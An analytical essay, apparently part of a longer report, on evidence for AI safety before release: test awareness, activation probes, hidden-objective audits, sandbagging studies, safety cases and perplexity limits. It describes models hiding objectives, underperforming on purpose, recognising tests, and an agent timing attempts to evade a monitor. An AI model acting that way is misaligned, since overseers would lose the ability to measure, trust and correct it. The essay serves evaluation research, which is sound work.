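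Models would suspect a test even if tests were perfectly realistic. One commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release* notes that broken tools and unexpectedly altered files prompt such suspicions in real use too. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, proposes removing descriptions of particular tests from training data so that models know less about them, but says the case for this rests largely on intuition so far.

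Data from real use avoids the problem of making tests realistic, but a developer has none for a model it hasn't released. Outsiders rarely get this data because users' conversations are private, and OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative evidence is often available only to the companies themselves. If the failure being studied is serious, someone may also be harmed before the sample is large enough to measure it.

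Evaluators have sometimes declined to draw a conclusion. In Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo said that such low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because Astra so often recognised the tests and testing time was short. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes a similar case, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of an Anthropic model because the model so often mentioned being tested.

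### Internal signs that a model recognises a test

Heidari and colleagues looked for recognition of being tested in the activations of six open-weight models. They built a linear probe from 16 pairs of sentences, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They tried it on real conversations and questions from an honesty benchmark. At each model's best layer, the probe rated the real conversation as more like real use than the benchmark question over 70% of the time, where chance is 50%.

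The models' responses were a poor guide to these readings. At least 93.9% of each model's responses to the benchmark contained no sign of awareness, and the probe could hardly predict which responses would contain one. But when Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations of four models towards the "evaluator" side, at least three of the four mentioned testing more often. So the direction the probe had found could influence what the models wrote.

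Benchmark questions also differ from ordinary conversation in style, so a probe like this may partly be detecting tidy prose. And a model can represent the difference between a test and a conversation without behaving differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes the most useful demonstration for a safety tester. In 2025 Tim Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users.

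This result fits badly with the strong form of the behavioural thesis, that only behaviour is reliable evidence. The model's behaviour in the ordinary test was misleading, and an intervention on its activations corrected it. A defender of the thesis could answer that researchers know the correction was right only because they knew how the model treated real users. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* similarly argues that researchers cannot validate probes or written remarks as signs of test awareness without data from deployment.

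That is a good argument for the weak form, which requires only that someone eventually check internal evidence against behaviour, but not for the strong form. Doctors validated blood tests for infections on patients who had fallen ill, and now use them on people with no symptoms. Validating the tests this way didn't make symptoms the only reliable evidence of infection.

Still, doctors have validated their tests on thousands of patients, whereas Hua and colleagues planted the difference in their model themselves. A signal that detects a planted difference might miss one that arose in ordinary training, and a signal that works in routine conversations might fail when a model has a rare chance to do serious damage. Adding internal signals to behavioural tests therefore helps only to the extent that the signals change less than behaviour does between cases researchers can check and cases they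 can't. For test awareness, researchers can measure this change by comparing the signal with a sample from real use. They have no such sample for consciousness, because no later behaviour would show whether an indicator had been right.

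## How evaluators combine behavioural and internal evidence

Developers have to decide whether to release a model before they have any data from its real use. In 2026 they still rely mostly on behavioural evidence, though some now use internal evidence to judge how far to trust the behavioural results.

### Release decisions

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) ties safeguards to what a model can do. If a model reaches the "High" threshold in a dangerous field, OpenAI will not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

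eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it was rewriting its safety rules, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI was still applying the existing thresholds in September. Its *Path to Astra* describes GPT-6 Astra as the first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown security holes and work out attacks on many strongly defended systems, with little human direction.

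Behaviour is very good evidence that a model has crossed a capability threshold. If a model writes a program to exploit a flaw, testers can check whether the program works without a theory of how the model found the flaw. Failure is weaker evidence that a model is below the threshold, because the testers may have given it poor tools or too little time, or the model may have been holding back.

Astra's system card also had to address whether the model would misuse its abilities. Two of its main sources of evidence, Apollo Research's tests for deception and the replayed coding tasks, were behavioural. When Anthropic audited Claude Mythos 5.2, it did use internal evidence, checking the model's internal activity for signs that it recognised a test.

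| Question | Evidence | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Has Astra reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity? | Cybersecurity evaluations | Behaviour |
| Does Astra deceive people or sabotage work? | Apollo's tests | Behaviour |
| Does Astra misbehave in ordinary coding work? | Replayed tasks and written reasoning | Behaviour |
| Did awareness of being tested influence what Mythos 5.2 chose to do? | Readings of its activations | Internal evidence |

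The reading in the last row was useful because it gave Anthropic a reason to trust its behavioural results less, but it didn't establish whether Mythos was safe.

Anthropic's capability tracking doesn't need internal evidence either. The online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describe how Anthropic's risk evaluations for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, used a version of the index to track progress over time.

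Outside evaluators may soon see more of a model than its outputs. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire as the organisations that will examine the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models. The arrangements include a secure site, discussions with employees, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and rules on publication. Employees could tell evaluators things that the model's answers and activations would not reveal, such as whether the developer trained it on questions resembling the test.

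### Searching for a hidden objective

The best-known experiment on the value of access is *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, which Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published in March 2025. They gave a model an objective that auditors would be unlikely to guess, which was to exploit errors in reward models. Reward models are programs that score a language model's answers during training, so that people don't have to judge each one.

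The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes a higher score if they contain chocolate. They trained the model on documents describing these errors, then trained it to exploit most of them and not to reveal what it was doing. The model went on to exploit some errors that it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned a general objective as well as a list of habits. A user would have seen only odd details, such as chocolate in a dish that didn't need it.

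Four teams who did not know how the model had been trained then had up to three days to investigate it. Three of them could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three discovered the objective. Between them, they used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not discover the objective.

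The experiment provides weaker support for internal evidence than is often claimed, because the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights. The data contained documents about the errors the model was exploiting, so a team could have made great progress by searching them without examining any activations. If a model picks up a bad objective by accident, there may be no document that describes it.

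Four teams is also a very small sample. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access.

The experiment shows that people can find a well-hidden objective in a model when they know there is probably one to find. It doesn't show how often they would raise a false alarm, because every team examined the same model, which had one. The false-alarm rate matters a great deal if few models conceal an objective. Suppose that 2% of models do, and that an audit flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 18 that conceal an objective and 98 that don't, so only about 16% of its flags would be correct.

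### Models that underperform on purpose

A later study, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), did include innocent models. A red team prepared five models and trained some of them to do worse than they could under certain conditions. This deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging, and it could keep a dangerous model below a threshold like OpenAI's. A blue team could not reliably tell which models were sandbagging.

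Behavioural tests failed because the red team's models convincingly imitated weaker models. They gave the same kinds of wrong answer as models that were actually weak, so the blue team had little evidence for telling them apart. Linear probes on the activations looked more promising, but other behaviour that the red team had trained into the models could make the probes' results wrong.

The most effective method was to train the suspect models a little. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored the sandbagging models' full performance. The same training sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been.

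An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can write a dangerous program doesn't need to know why it failed at first. If it succeeds after a little training, it should count as capable. This test requires access to the weights, or at least permission to train the model, but almost no theory about what the activations mean, and it produces behavioural evidence. An evaluator who wants to know whether the model is honest does need to distinguish sandbagging from slow learning, and neither the probes nor the training could reliably do that.

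### Safety cases

None of these methods is good enough alone, so developers need a way to combine them. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers already write them for nuclear plants and aircraft. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides one into four parts:

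- objectives, which state how safe the system has to be;
- arguments that it meets them;
- evidence for the arguments;
- the scope, meaning the conditions in which the argument holds.

In September 2026 OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run continues with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers or actions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because new and complex behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which models misbehave.

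In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* added safety cases to the company's process, as well as a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. According to the post, frontier training now runs without live internet access, OpenAI uses its strongest models to search continually for weaknesses in its containment measures, and a central system can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

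A safety case can use any kind of evidence that supports its argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* suggests that developers of current systems could use tests to argue that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe. Astra's developer can no longer argue this about cybersecurity. For more dangerous systems, a developer can argue that its safeguards work or that the model won't use its abilities to do harm. The first argument can rest largely on evidence about the safeguards themselves, but the second depends on the model's dispositions.

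An example with invented numbers shows how the pieces fit together, and where they can come apart. Suppose a developer wants to show that a coding agent will get away with a serious unauthorised action in at most one task out of 50,000. It argues as follows:

1. The agent attempts such an action in at most one task out of 1,000. If 3,000 randomly chosen test tasks contain no attempt, the developer can be 95% confident of this.
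2. The monitor misses at most one attempt in 50. If it catches all of 150 attempts that the developer has staged, the developer can be 95% confident of this as well.
3. Multiplying 1/1,000 by 1/50 gives one in 50,000.

The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on two assumptions. One is that the agent behaves in the tests as it will in use, which may be false if it recognises tests. The other is that the monitor catches the agent's own attempts as reliably as the staged ones. An agent that made attempts only when it expected the monitor to miss them could succeed once in 1,000 tasks, fifty times as often as the safety case allows.

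More tests of the same kind would not support either assumption. Internal evidence could help support the first if a well-validated probe found no sign that the agent had distinguished the tests from real work. But a weak probe would add little, and could make the case worse if reviewers stopped looking because of it. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from a partial or mistaken understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

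Whoever writes a safety case also chooses its objectives, arguments and scope. A reviewer can challenge these choices, but reasonable reviewers may disagree about whether the case succeeds. This makes safety cases awkward as the basis of an agreement between competitors, who may want a number instead.

### Perplexity as a limit on AI

In November, OpenAI proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Its chief scientist argued for this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and published the company's own figures with the proposal.

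To calculate perplexity, a researcher gives the model a passage one piece at a time and records the probability, p, that it assigned to each piece that actually came next. For a passage of N pieces:

loss = −(1/N) × (log₂p₁ + log₂p₂ + … + log₂p_N)

perplexity = 2^loss

Suppose the probabilities for four pieces were 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8. Their base-2 logarithms are −1, −2, −1 and −3, so the loss is 1.75 bits per piece and the perplexity is about 3.4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 3.4 equally likely pieces. A better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers often use natural logarithms instead, which changes the loss but not the perplexity, as long as they raise e, rather than 2, to the power of the loss.

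A program using the model would also need roughly seven bits to store the passage, which is why Pachocki describes training a predictor and training a compressor as the same thing.

Perplexity is about as close as anyone has come to the kind of measurement a behaviourist would want. It uses only a model's output probabilities, so nobody has to decide what reasoning is, mark an essay or interpret an activation. The same model gets practically the same score on the same text every time. Perplexity also avoids the problem most benchmarks have of becoming useless once models answer nearly every question correctly.

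On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how much smarter than people AI may become, and pass each limit only after showing that they have enough safeguards (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Altman and Brockman call perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ", and think the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They do not propose a figure for that limit or say who would check that companies comply.

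Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published Anthropic's figures in return. He considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. But he sees three drawbacks to using loss as a limit: it misses much of what makes models capable, companies could easily game it, and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

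The evidence for the first drawback is strong. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. They had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. If companies had agreed in 2023 on a limit slightly below GPT-4's loss, it would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3 and GPT-5.2.

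Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit on loss would now slow important progress. It would also give companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit doesn't cover and which Kaplan worries has alignment problems of its own. Lorica adds, citing Anthropic's post, that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

The developer itself could easily sandbag this measure, because it needs a *worse* score to stay within the limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, remark that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "Z". Suppose one piece of text in 200 contains a z, and the model gives each of these pieces a probability of one in a trillion instead of the usual one in 100. Its perplexity rises by about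 12%, although it can still do nearly everything it could before.

A regulator could forbid such tricks, but would then have to judge whether a company had a good reason for each choice it made in training, so measuring perplexity would no longer be enough to decide whether the company had complied. Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit is harder to game than a requirement to write an acceptable safety case, because perplexity is at least a concrete measurement. They would accept such a limit as one part of a wider set of rules, though they prefer other proposals.

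Comparing companies is difficult too. Mowshowitz notes that models split text into pieces in different ways, which changes the score. Suppose two models read the same 1,000 characters:

| | Pieces | Perplexity | Bits per piece | Bits for the whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 250 | 8 | 3.00 | 750 |
| Model B | 200 | 12 | 3.58 | 717 |

Model A has the lower perplexity per token, but Model B predicts the text better because it needs fewer bits to encode all of it. Measuring bits per character corrects for this, but evaluators still have to choose a text. Public text may appear in the training data, in which case the score partly measures memorization. Outsiders can't check results on private text, such as the internal code that OpenAI used.

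Even a perfectly fair comparison would leave the largest gap, between predicting text and performing a specific task. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* gives one reason. Pretraining loss falls predictably as models grow, but a multiple-choice score depends on how the probability of the right answer compares with the probabilities of a few specific wrong ones. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 20%, which lowers the loss. If it also raises the probability of one wrong answer from 5% to 25%, it will now get the question wrong.

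Pachocki acknowledges much of this. Larsen and colleagues list four difficulties he raises himself: comparing companies, the gap between perplexity and practical evaluations, progress outside pretraining, and uncertainty about how low the loss can go. The loss can't reach zero, because some of what people write is unpredictable.

Everyone can define perplexity, so researchers can measure it without settling disputes about the mind. They face those disputes again when they have to say what level of perplexity is dangerous. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Until someone can make such predictions, a company that wants to know whether a model is safe to build will have to test what it does.

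### What European law asks for

Lawmakers faced a similar choice when they decided which models to regulate. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that laws in several jurisdictions are based on the assumption that larger-scale pretraining is the way to more capable AI, which reasoning models had already put in doubt. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This is evidence about how a developer made the model, not about its behaviour or internals. Its advantage is that the developer knows it before running any tests.

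Article 55 of the Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". As part of this evaluation, the provider must conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do something harmful. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Article 92 allows the European Commission to conduct its own evaluation of a model, and to request access through the provider's ordinary interface or by further technical means, including source code.

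The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, and companies can choose whether to sign it. Signatories agree to assess what a model can do, what it tends to do and what effects it has. The code's examples of suitable methods include question sets, benchmarks, longer tasks, adversarial testing, simulations, and studies of how much a model helps people with a harmful task. It also mentions model organisms, models that researchers deliberately give a bad property to study it, as Marks and colleagues did. None of these methods requires reading activations, but the list is open, so a company could add methods that do.

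The code is stricter about how well companies test. Evaluations should have internal validity (no methodological faults), external validity (results that hold outside the test environment) and reproducibility (results that other people can obtain again). Signatories must also draw out a model's abilities as thoroughly as a realistic misuser could, and reduce the risk of the model deceiving them during the evaluation, for instance by sandbagging. They must keep monitoring a model after its release and, with some exceptions, use independent outside evaluators.

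These requirements are sensible, but the one about deception is much harder to meet than the others. An evaluator can improve a model's tools and repeat a test in a new setting, but the sandbagging study found that nobody yet has a dependable way to tell that a model is deceiving the evaluator, even with access to its internals. A company that makes a serious attempt may therefore satisfy the code and still get the wrong answer.

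Developers have fitted these obligations to the procedures they already had. OpenAI (2026) said in May that its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how its practices align with the code and with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and that its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. The governance framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It applies to models the company has released and, in some cases, to models that only its staff use, when the risk is that a model might evade oversight.

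### Choosing evidence for a question

Whether a model is safe is too broad a question for any one kind of evidence to answer, so evaluators do better to split it into narrower questions. They rarely have to look inside a model to find out whether it can do a task. To find out whether it is concealing something, they have to consider internal evidence and the training data, because a model that conceals well will give reassuring answers.

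| Question | Evidence it needs | Main way that evidence fails |
|---|---|---|
| Can it do this task? | Success on new problems, with good tools and enough attempts, and after a little training if the model may be holding back | The evaluator mistakes a failure for inability, or a memorised answer for ability |
| Will it do so in new conditions? | Tests in varied conditions, a random sample of real use, and an account of the mechanism that has already predicted new results | The new conditions differ from the tested ones in a way that nobody thought of |
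| Is it concealing something? | Behaviour in situations where it has no reason to conceal anything, a search of its training data, and internal signals that researchers have checked on both guilty and innocent models | The model recognises the tests, or the signals detect planted deception but miss the kind that arises by accident |
| How does it do it? | Patterns of errors and response times, and changes to its internals whose effects the proposed mechanism predicts | A different mechanism predicts the same results |
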